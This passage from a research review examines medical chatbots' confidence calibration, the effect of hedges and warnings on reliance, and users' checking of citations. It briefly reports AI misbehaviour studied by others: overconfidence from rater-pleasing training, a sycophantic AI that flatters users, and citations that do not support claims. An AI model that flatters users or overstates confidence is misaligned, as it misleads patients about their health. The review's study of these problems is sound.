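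A second pressure comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zhou and colleagues examined the data developers use for this and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. They identify this stage as a major source of overconfidence. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later training to follow instructions and please raters makes calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

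If training causes the problem, different training should reduce it. The Brier score can serve as a penalty because a model can't improve its average result by overstating its confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Senoglu and colleagues built their training around this penalty. They also blacked out the image in some questions and replaced the wrong options in others, so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when needed evidence was missing.

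Across the three sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.155. On the hardest set it fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but the AUROC was 0.514, still no better than chance. After training, the model's stated confidence better reflected that it was usually wrong on such questions, but didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at holding back when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of all the models on a general test of factual recall, but ranked 15th on how often it held back instead of giving a wrong answer.

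### What would settle the question

Developers publish little evidence about whether their models' stated confidence can be trusted. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although they say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes evaluations of health answers in which physicians write the marking criteria, and one aim is that answers explain uncertainty without overstating confidence. OpenAI reports results from one of these evaluations, HealthBench, for GPT-6 Astra. Criteria like these can reward an answer for sounding suitably unsure, but finding out whether unsure answers are more often wrong requires comparing stated confidence with correctness across many answers.

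Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests the diagnostic safety of the newest models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5 points, but Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and two others scored too close to it to separate them. AI models, including some in the ranking, wrote the reference answers. A designer also can't tell from a single safety score how often any of these models is right when it says it is "80% sure".

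A convincing test would ask the consumer product, not just the underlying model, questions in patients' own words and with facts missing. Doctors would judge each answer without seeing the AI's stated confidence. They would assess the recommended level of care as well as the diagnosis, because a system can correctly identify reflux but wrongly advise the patient to stay at home.

The questions would also have to be new. Models may have seen old exam questions in training, which could raise both their accuracy and their confidence in ways that don't carry over to new cases. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) controls for this by testing open models on Spain's exam for medical residents and reporting calibration and discrimination separately for older exams and the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after the models were released. It also checks whether models give wrong reasons for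 right answers by comparing their grounds for rejecting each option with a physician's commentary. A patient who reads the explanation could act on a bad reason even if the diagnosis is correct.

Such a test needs to be large because good models make few errors. If 2% of answers are wrong and the marks catch about 80% of those, researchers need about 62 errors, and therefore about 3,100 graded answers, to measure that 80% to within ten points either way. To measure the catch rate for emergencies alone, they would need about 62 missed emergencies, so the test would have to include a much larger share of dangerous cases than users normally bring.

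The most useful result would be the share of errors that get marked when the system marks a fixed share of answers, such as 20%. Random marking would catch 20% of the errors. If the marks on a current chatbot caught close to 80%, including most of the missed emergencies, users could find most of the errors by checking only the marked answers. If the marks caught 30%, users would miss most of the errors even if they checked every marked answer. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the model, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 show how much the results can differ between models.

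## Does stated uncertainty change how far people rely on the advice?

Experiments suggest that a plain statement of doubt at the start of an answer modestly changes what people do, and that people often miss fainter signs of doubt. There are few such experiments. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects people's trust in AI and found only three that varied how confident the system sounded. Of the 33 studies, 24 measured trust only through participants' self-reports.

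### An experiment with "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured people's behavior as well as their feelings. They recruited American crowdworkers in September 2023 and kept 404 after quality checks that removed more than a third. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most lay people wouldn't know the answer and a search engine wouldn't give it directly. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw an answer labeled as coming from "AI system A", which was taken from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers selected the questions so that Copilot was right on four and wrong on four.

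One group saw these answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The hedge was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong and could help only by making people more careful.

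| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, and both effects were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not significantly. (People in the last group never saw the AI's answers, so their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

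When the AI hedged, people in the first-person group said they had based their final answer on their own internet search 34% of the time, compared with 23% when it didn't hedge. Most people who saw hedges thought they meant the AI had failed to find a clear answer, though a few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges), although they rated its ability and honesty about the same. One called it "very non-committal". A company that adds such hedges might therefore lose users to a rival whose chatbot sounds surer.

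### What the artificial error rate does to the comparison

The people without the AI were the most accurate, and they were faster than the group that saw unhedged answers. This AI was wrong half the time, so the result doesn't show that people are better off without a chatbot in general. Kim and colleagues also reported the results separately for right and wrong AI answers. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers scored 88.5%, about 11 points higher than the 77.9% scored by people without it. When it was wrong, they scored 33.0%, about 32 points lower than the 64.7% scored by people without it.

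These figures can be used to roughly estimate scores for an AI with any error rate. If the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, people who use it should score *a* × 88.5 + (1 − *a*) × 33.0, and people who don't should score *a* × 77.9 + (1 − *a*) × 64.7.

| AI accuracy | Expected score with the AI | Expected score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 71% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 83% | 77% |
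| 95% | 86% | 77% |

The AI neither helps nor hurts overall when it is right about 75% of the time, and it helps above that. (The first row is slightly lower than the published overall scores, which come from a separate statistical model.) The 75% estimate assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they would probably trust it more, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

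The study's error rate also makes hedging look more helpful than it would be with a more accurate AI. In the first-person group, hedging a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% (8.4 points), while hedging a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% (3.0 points). With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gain outweighs the loss. But if an AI were right 95% of the time and still hedged at random, 100 hedges would lead to about 2.9 fewer right decisions when its answers were right and 0.4 more when they were wrong.

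Hedges therefore have to fall mostly on wrong answers. If every answer matters equally, a first-person hedge pays for itself only when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong:

3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 0.26

In the earlier example, two systems each marked 20 out of 100 answers. Eight of the better system's marked answers were wrong (40%), so hedging them would help. Only two of the worse system's marked answers were wrong (10%), so hedging them would do more harm than good.

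Kim and colleagues' rates can replace some of the invented figures in the case for plain answers. In that example, a model gave 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and the system marked 16 of them along with 294 right answers. At Kim and colleagues' rates, people would make 8.8 fewer right decisions where the marked answer was right (294 × 0.03) and 1.3 more where it was wrong (16 × 0.084). For the marks to break even, a caught error would have to matter about 6.6 times as much as a lost right answer, which is close to the 8.2 in the original calculation. The rates come from an exploratory analysis of a small number of questions, though, so the true ratio could be quite different.

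Kim and colleagues' participants also had nothing at stake, because they answered set questions for a flat fee. Someone worried about their own symptoms may respond very differently to stated uncertainty.

### A survey in which tone hardly registered

Denecke and Gabarron's survey seems to contradict the experiment. In it, 115 people saw 15 short exchanges and rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale. In the accurate exchanges, firm answers averaged 5.4 and tentative ones 5.3. In the inaccurate exchanges, firm answers averaged 4.0 and tentative ones 4.1. Tone made almost no difference to the ratings, but inaccurate advice scored more than a point lower than accurate advice, so people apparently heard it as less confident however it was phrased.

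Between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each piece of inaccurate advice, not counting those who were undecided. For example, 27% judged the bad advice about chest pain accurate and 31% were neutral, so fewer than half rejected it.

Tentative phrasing did not make people more cautious about wrong advice either. Their average willingness to follow it was 3.7 when it was tentative and 2.6 when it was firm. The difference may be due to the topics, since the tentative errors concerned chest pain and headaches, while the firm ones concerned rashes, heartburn and a child's fever. One firm answer also included the claim that heartburn "is never dangerous", and people may distrust such a sweeping claim more easily than a milder one.

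The disclaimers had no consistent effect. For the seven exchanges with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. For the eight without one, the paper gives a range from 41% to about 88%, but its other percentages imply a minimum of at least 63%. Either way, the ranges overlap almost completely. The disclaimers varied in wording, from "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" to a request to consult a healthcare provider.

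The survey's design can't separate the effects of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. A proper test would show the same advice in every combination of the three. Denecke and Gabarron used only three AI-written exchanges for each health problem and labelled them accurate or inaccurate themselves. They also measured what people said they would do, which may not match what they would do with real symptoms.

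More importantly, the survey included no check that the tentative answers sounded tentative. One told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which reads as reassurance. The survey is fairly good evidence that a "probably" inside a reassuring sentence fails to warn people, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that opens by saying it isn't sure.

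### How readers infer confidence from the text

Chatbots rarely display a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the prose how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this by asking 301 people to read AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was correct. The readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60), while the models' internal probabilities did so fairly well (0.75 to 0.78). The models' prose therefore left out useful information about how reliable each answer was.

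The researchers then changed the wording. Readers' estimates were much lower with an opening such as "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and were highest with "I am sure". Long explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers did about as well with a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was.

The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's real confidence. In those ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. When people overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

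This fits with the gain in the Copilot experiment, where people could search the internet. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only the AI's answer and their own knowledge, so a warning could alert them to a doubtful answer but couldn't help them find a better one. A person at home is usually closer to the situation in the Copilot experiment, because they can search, ring a pharmacist, or remember that the discomfort comes on when they climb the stairs. The hedge would be more useful if it included advice on which of these to do.

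### When uncertainty information raises trust

Showing uncertainty can also make people trust a system more. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed pharmacists checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference image. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each of 100 bottles and was right 82% of the time. Half of the pharmacists also saw a small chart of how certain the AI was.

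By the end of the session, the pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more, but this result is fragile. The P value was 0.04 on the researchers' one-sided test and would be about 0.07 on a two-sided test. Average trust over the whole session did not differ significantly.

From one bottle to the next, trust rose more with the chart than without it when the AI correctly approved a bottle, and fell more when it approved the wrong drug. The chart had shown high certainty in those wrong approvals, so the researchers think the pharmacists were reacting to a confident error. Trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, apparently because the chart usually showed doubt in those cases.

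The AI approved the wrong drug only twice in the 100 trials, so the finding about confident errors rests on very few cases. The researchers also did not analyse whether the chart reduced the pharmacists' mistakes, which matters more than whether they liked the AI. And the pharmacists learned the right answer after every bottle, so they could see whether the AI's certainty was justified. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about heartburn may never find out whether it was right. A chart or percentage could still raise that person's trust by making the system look open and exact, even if the numbers are poor, and they would have no feedback to correct that impression. Some pharmacists also found the chart hard to read, and some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, which showed uncertainty at three levels of detail, complained that they couldn't tell where the values came from.

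### How often chatbots add disclaimers and referrals

Sharma and colleagues found that explicit disclaimers had almost vanished by 2025. However, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that 97% of answers in July 2025 still advised seeing a professional.

That study put 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 40 of the questions as highly urgent. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. However, GPT-4o told people to seek help urgently in only 23 of its answers, and two of those were for questions of low urgency. So at least 19 of the 40 urgent questions got weaker advice, usually to see a doctor with no mention of hurry. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals, and at least 47 of them were for questions that the raters had not considered highly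 urgent. (GPT-4o did the scoring of the answers, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate to substantial.)

Explicit disclaimers matched urgency less closely. Across all years of Sharma and colleagues' study, they appeared on 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines. Models that read medical images more accurately also used fewer disclaimers. That might be reasonable if disclaimers reflected uncertainty, but the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show whether any model added disclaimers to the answers it was most likely to get wrong.

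Neither study examined whether disclaimers or referrals were related to the accuracy of the medical advice in each answer. A referral that appears on 97% of answers can't show which ones are doubtful, although its strength may help show how soon to act. Models may also give less information about uncertainty when people need it most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

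### What warnings do to trust and behaviour

A short general disclaimer does little to lower people's trust in advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on passages of advice and found that people generally still rated the passages as credible. They trusted medical and wellness content more than financial content. Bold disclaimers at the end had the largest average effect, but the differences between positions were not significant.

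More detailed warnings lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards describing the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad health answer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

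The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks, and adding an explanation of how language models work had no clear effect. Without the cards, people who knew less about AI trusted it more than people who knew more. The cards reduced their trust by a larger amount, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

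However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI for health. Average confidence went from 3.97 to 3.85, a drop that was not significant. Seeing the cards went with higher confidence among people who understood AI better and lower confidence among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people could tell good advice from bad, so the lower trust could have been an improvement or under-reliance. A separate preregistered study of 2,610 people suggests that the lower trust might not have changed how people acted. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A basic label saying the system was an AI had no measurable effect. Labels that described the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard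 deviations, but had limited effect on how far people took the AI's advice. In the Copilot experiment, nearly the opposite happened. First-person hedges changed people's answers but not their beliefs about the system's ability and honesty. A drop in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people will reject bad advice, and a hedge has not necessarily failed if trust stays the same.

### Why the studies disagree

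The simplest explanation is that the hedges differed in strength. Readers are more likely to notice "I'm not sure, but" in place of a "Yes" than "probably" in the middle of a reassuring sentence. Steyvers and colleagues also found large effects with blunt statements of doubt. This difference could explain much of the conflict, but the studies differ in several other ways.

First-person wording gets most of the attention, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. Kim and colleagues found a significant effect for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones, yet when they compared the two hedged groups directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the hedged answer more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with a drop from 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person hedge.

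One possible reason is that first-person hedges make people doubt the system's other answers too. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. Participants' written comments afterwards also fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. People may doubt the AI as a whole when it says "I'm not sure", but only the one claim when it says "it's not clear". This is only a plausible reading, because the numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory.

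If this result is right, it eases the worry that the errors-remaining formula would lead people to treat unhedged answers as safe. Neither hedged group caught noticeably fewer of the errors in unhedged answers than the group without hedges did. But eight questions in one sitting may be too few for people to learn to be less careful when an answer has no hedge.

The position of a hedge could also matter, because a reader who has already accepted a diagnosis may not revise it when a hedge follows. Both experiments that found clear effects put the hedge at the start, so they can't show whether it would have worked elsewhere. *The Transparency Trap* varied the position, but it used general disclaimers, which people may ignore wherever they appear.

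Contrast with unhedged answers explains less of the difference in results, because participants in both studies saw a mixture. Kim and colleagues' participants saw four hedged and four unhedged answers, and Denecke and Gabarron's saw seven tentative answers and eight firm ones. A hedge should stand out more if the same system usually sounds sure. Contrast may still be necessary for a hedge to work, and a chatbot that hedged everything would provide none.

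The stakes also differed, but what people already knew probably matters more. Most people have some idea of what to do about chest pain or a feverish child, so they can judge the advice by its content. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people had no opinion, so the hedge was one of the few cues available. If this is right, hedges would help most with questions about drug interactions or rare conditions, where users most need another source, and least with familiar symptoms.

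### A trial that could decide between the explanations

A useful trial would give people the same medical cases and AI advice, changing one feature of the uncertainty statement at a time.

| Version | Compared with | A difference would show the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| "It's probably", at the start | "It's not clear, but", at the start | Strength |
| "It's not clear, but", at the start | "I'm not sure, but", at the start | First-person wording |
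| "I'm not sure, but", at the start | The same doubt, at the end | Placement |
| "I'm not sure, but", on some answers | The same hedge on every answer | Contrast |

Two more groups would complete the study, one that sees the advice without hedges and one that has no chatbot. The group without a chatbot would show how much people already know about each case and whether hedged advice is better than an ordinary search.

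A study might give each participant ten cases, some minor and some dangerous, with wrong advice on two of them. The researchers would hedge one of the two wrong answers and a few of the right ones. Participants could look things up, as they could at home, before choosing whether to stay at home, see a doctor this week or get urgent help. Doctors would have decided the right choice for each case beforehand. The main results would be how often participants followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. The researchers would report these separately because a single accuracy score depends on the error rate they chose.

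The trial would need about 370 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55% in the share of people who follow a hedged wrong answer. Seven groups would take about 2,600 people, roughly as many as in the warning-label study. Testing whether hedges work differently for minor and dangerous cases would take several times as many.

The comparison between "It's not clear, but" and "I'm not sure, but" would be the most useful to developers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only the first-person wording made people less willing to use the system. If the impersonal wording stopped people from following wrong advice just as well, a chatbot could express doubt about one answer without discouraging people from using its other answers.

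## Do people check medical answers, and does checking catch errors?

A hedge can make people doubt an answer, but they have to check it to find out whether the doubt is justified. In two experiments that recorded clicks, people opened a source for between a quarter and a little over half of the AI answers they saw. In one of them, most people who opened a source still followed the AI when it was wrong. Some uncertainty marks led people to check less. Many citations in AI medical answers don't support the statements next to them.

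### When a mark takes the place of a check

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* provides the most direct evidence on medical questions. The researchers gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Nearly all the participants had a university degree, and none had a medical job. They could easily check an answer by opening links in it or using a Google search panel beside it.

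One group saw no uncertainty marks, and each of the other three saw a different kind. A bar showed the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. Red shading showed the model's uncertainty about each word.

| Marks shown for | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
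|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% | 34.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | no significant drop | no significant drop | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 31.8% | 24.7% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | no significant drop | no significant drop | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced both kinds of checking, and the shaded words increased agreement with the AI. None of the marks significantly changed how often people answered correctly.

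The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a form of "internal verification". Someone who wonders whether an answer is reliable normally has to look elsewhere. The diagram gave arguments on both sides with a figure for each, so it looked as if somebody had already checked the answer. But the model that wrote the answer also produced the arguments and figures.

People's comments afterwards fit this explanation. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw the shading. One explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. While people who saw the diagram checked less, it also made them less confident in their own answers (3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no marks).

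Link-opening fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, so each remaining check would have to be about 1.75 times as likely to fall on a wrong answer for people to find the same number of errors. People who saw the diagram checked wrong answers more often than right ones, but the size of the difference is unclear because the paper's figures for it conflict with its overall rates. Checking wrong answers more often did not lead to more correct answers.

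The study can't show whether the level of detail or the style of display reduced checking, because the bar, the diagram and the shading differ in both. The model's uncertainty figures were also uncalibrated, and better ones might have guided people to the errors. For now, the results favour one simple mark with a specific check beside it over a detailed display of the model's uncertainty.

### Checking in ordinary conversations

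People in an experiment know they are being watched, and this experiment also put a search panel in front of them. Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real use instead in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message, using conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. The conversations cover all subjects, and they don't report results for health separately.

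In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation they could have checked. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, partly because the software that detected appeals to authority was right about two thirds of the time in a small audit, which would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%. The saved records also leave out some of what users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity contained a web address, although this search tool normally lists its sources. Even so, phrases like "studies show" often appear without a link to a source.

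In the chat, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they could have checked. This includes corrections and requests such as "What is your source?" The records don't include clicks or outside searches, so a person who called a pharmacist and then thanked the chatbot would count as having accepted the answer. A person who typed "Are you sure?" would count as having checked, although the reply came from the system that might have made the mistake. The share of answers that people check properly could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

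Users questioned or disputed answers far more often in some conversations than in others. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. An average checking rate can therefore hide many users who never check.

Hedges made little difference to whether users questioned an answer. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to accepting the answer, and 4% more likely to dispute it. When an answer suggested checking or confirming something, users were more than 20% more likely to do each. This mildly supports asking users directly to check, but chatbots may add such suggestions to answers that users would have doubted anyway.

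### What happens when people open a source

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people opened a source and whether they then got the answer right. In August 2024 the researchers gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI's answer was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The linked pages were all real and mostly accurate.

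| The AI's answer came with | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links improved accuracy in both cases, but when the AI was wrong, adding an explanation removed most of their benefit. This matters for medical chatbots because they nearly always explain their answers.

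When a wrong answer came with links, people opened at least one 25% of the time (154 of 616 cases). A minority of people did most of the checking. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could.

When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link to check it, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. Those who opened a link still gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time, although they spent about a minute longer on the question than people who didn't. Some may have skimmed the page. The pages also may not have given the right answer plainly, because Kim and colleagues found these links by asking an AI search engine to justify the wrong answers.

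Checking a right answer seemed to do no harm. People who opened a link were correct 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who didn't. This weakens the objection that uncertainty marks lead users away from right answers. But these comparisons don't prove that opening a link made people correct more often, because people chose whether to open one, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

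People also caught errors without leaving the page. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

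Software could look for contradictions before the user reads the answer. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* sets out two prompts that a patient could use, one asking the model to judge whether its previous answer is true and another asking it to find contradictions. The second seems more promising, because a model that has learned something false may confirm it, while a contradiction is present in the text itself. In the ChatGPT Health test, a contradiction check might have caught the answer that named early signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting.

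### When the citation doesn't match

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the linked pages were about the question. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, six people answered trivia questions with an AI whose citation either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. When the answer began with "I'm not sure", they opened the source 70% of the time, compared with 30% without that phrase. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of answers with an unrelated one.

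People can evidently tell when a cited page is unrelated to the answer. But half of the AI's answers were right, apparently whether or not the citation matched, so many of the answers people rejected for a bad citation were probably correct.

The pilot is too small to give a usable checking rate, and its figures are odd. They imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of answers with a matching one, although they could not tell which citations matched.

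### How often medical citations support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it fits the user's situation and what they intend to do. Auditors have mostly studied the first two.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup and used it to check whether cited sources supported seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, nearly half of GPT-4o's answers were not fully supported.

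Three newer audits suggest that invented sources are now a smaller problem than real sources that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent models on biomedical research questions and found that nearly all the cited sources existed. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of the search results. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and told them to support each claim with a word-for-word quote.

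| Audit | What it examined | Share fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | about 70% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations by three models on research questions | 37% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in Google's AI Overviews | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claims by the best of 14 models, GPT-5 mini | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claims by Claude Opus 5 | 37% |

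The percentages aren't comparable because the audits used different questions and standards. In OpenBioRQ, AI judges read only each paper's title and abstract, and found partial support for another 47% of citations. The 57% for AI Overviews could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. However, all four audits found that a large share of citations would not be enough to confirm the answer for a user who opened them.

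In one example from Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims without any citation. Overviews had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones, although this gap was much smaller among short questions.

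Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well citations supported an overview and how accurate it was. This is their most awkward result for anyone who recommends checking citations. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported citations scored no better than the rest, and overviews with no citations scored about the same. If this also holds for single statements, and 5 of 100 cited statements are wrong, then 43% of both the right and the wrong statements would lack support. A user who rejects every unsupported statement would reject about 2 of the wrong ones and 41 of the right ones.

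Checking citations also can't show a reader what an answer leaves out. Missing content, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. Someone could open every link in an answer about reflux, find that each page supports its claim, and never learn that discomfort on exertion can be a sign of heart trouble.

### Better quotes and independent sources

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the supporting passage inside the answer, but Zhang and colleagues found that models are far from providing it reliably. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them and partly supported most of the rest. For instance, a quote might support the choice of drug but not the dose.

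Much of this seems fixable. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A developer could run this kind of search before displaying the answer, then shorten or remove any claim that still lacked support.

*Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool for the narrower task of adding research evidence and personal accounts to other patients' health posts. Of the tool's 621 quotes, 601 matched the source directly or paraphrased it closely. A doctor reviewed 50 claims with such quotes and found that 43 followed directly from the quoted source, while the other seven needed further support. A tool designed around its sources can therefore do much better than the general products in these audits, though it still makes some claims that its quoted sources don't fully support.

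Users may do better to check an answer against sources other than the ones it cites. The ordinary search results that Agnoli and colleagues collected came more often from government and academic health sites, while the overviews cited more commercial publishers, but the difference in quality was small. The stronger reason to use an ordinary search, a leaflet or a pharmacist is that the chatbot has not selected the information.

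### Pointing people to what needs checking

Someone reading a long answer can't check every sentence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help people choose what to check. They asked 18 regular chatbot users to review AI-written texts about people, historical events and science before passing them to a teammate, with only five checks per text. The basic display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens showed a ranked list of doubtful points, with what might be wrong with each and how to check it.

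On average, people with the basic labels used 1.75 of their five checks on points that turned out to be correct, leaving 3.25 for real errors. People with U-Lens used only 0.13 on correct points, leaving 4.87 for real errors, about 50% more. They also finished about six and a half minutes sooner. But people still had to interpret what they found, and their judgements were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels. With so few people in the study, that difference was not statistically significant.

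Ten of the 18 people also said U-Lens helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a page. The equivalent for medicines would be to replace "check the leaflet" with "see whether the omeprazole leaflet mentions clopidogrel", which names a drug the user has said they take.

This narrowing can also leave errors in unmarked text unchecked. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. In the Copilot experiment, hedges on some answers did not make people noticeably worse at catching errors in the others, but participants could check as much as they wanted. The texts in the U-Lens study came from a small model and contained plenty of errors. With a better model, more of the points at the top of the list would be correct, and people might lose patience with the list.

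### Making people think before they accept

Jaidka and Cai's prompts and cooling-off periods are examples of cognitive forcing functions, which slow people down so that they reason about a suggestion before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". An AI system can similarly withhold its advice until the user has committed to an answer, or ask the user why the advice might be wrong.

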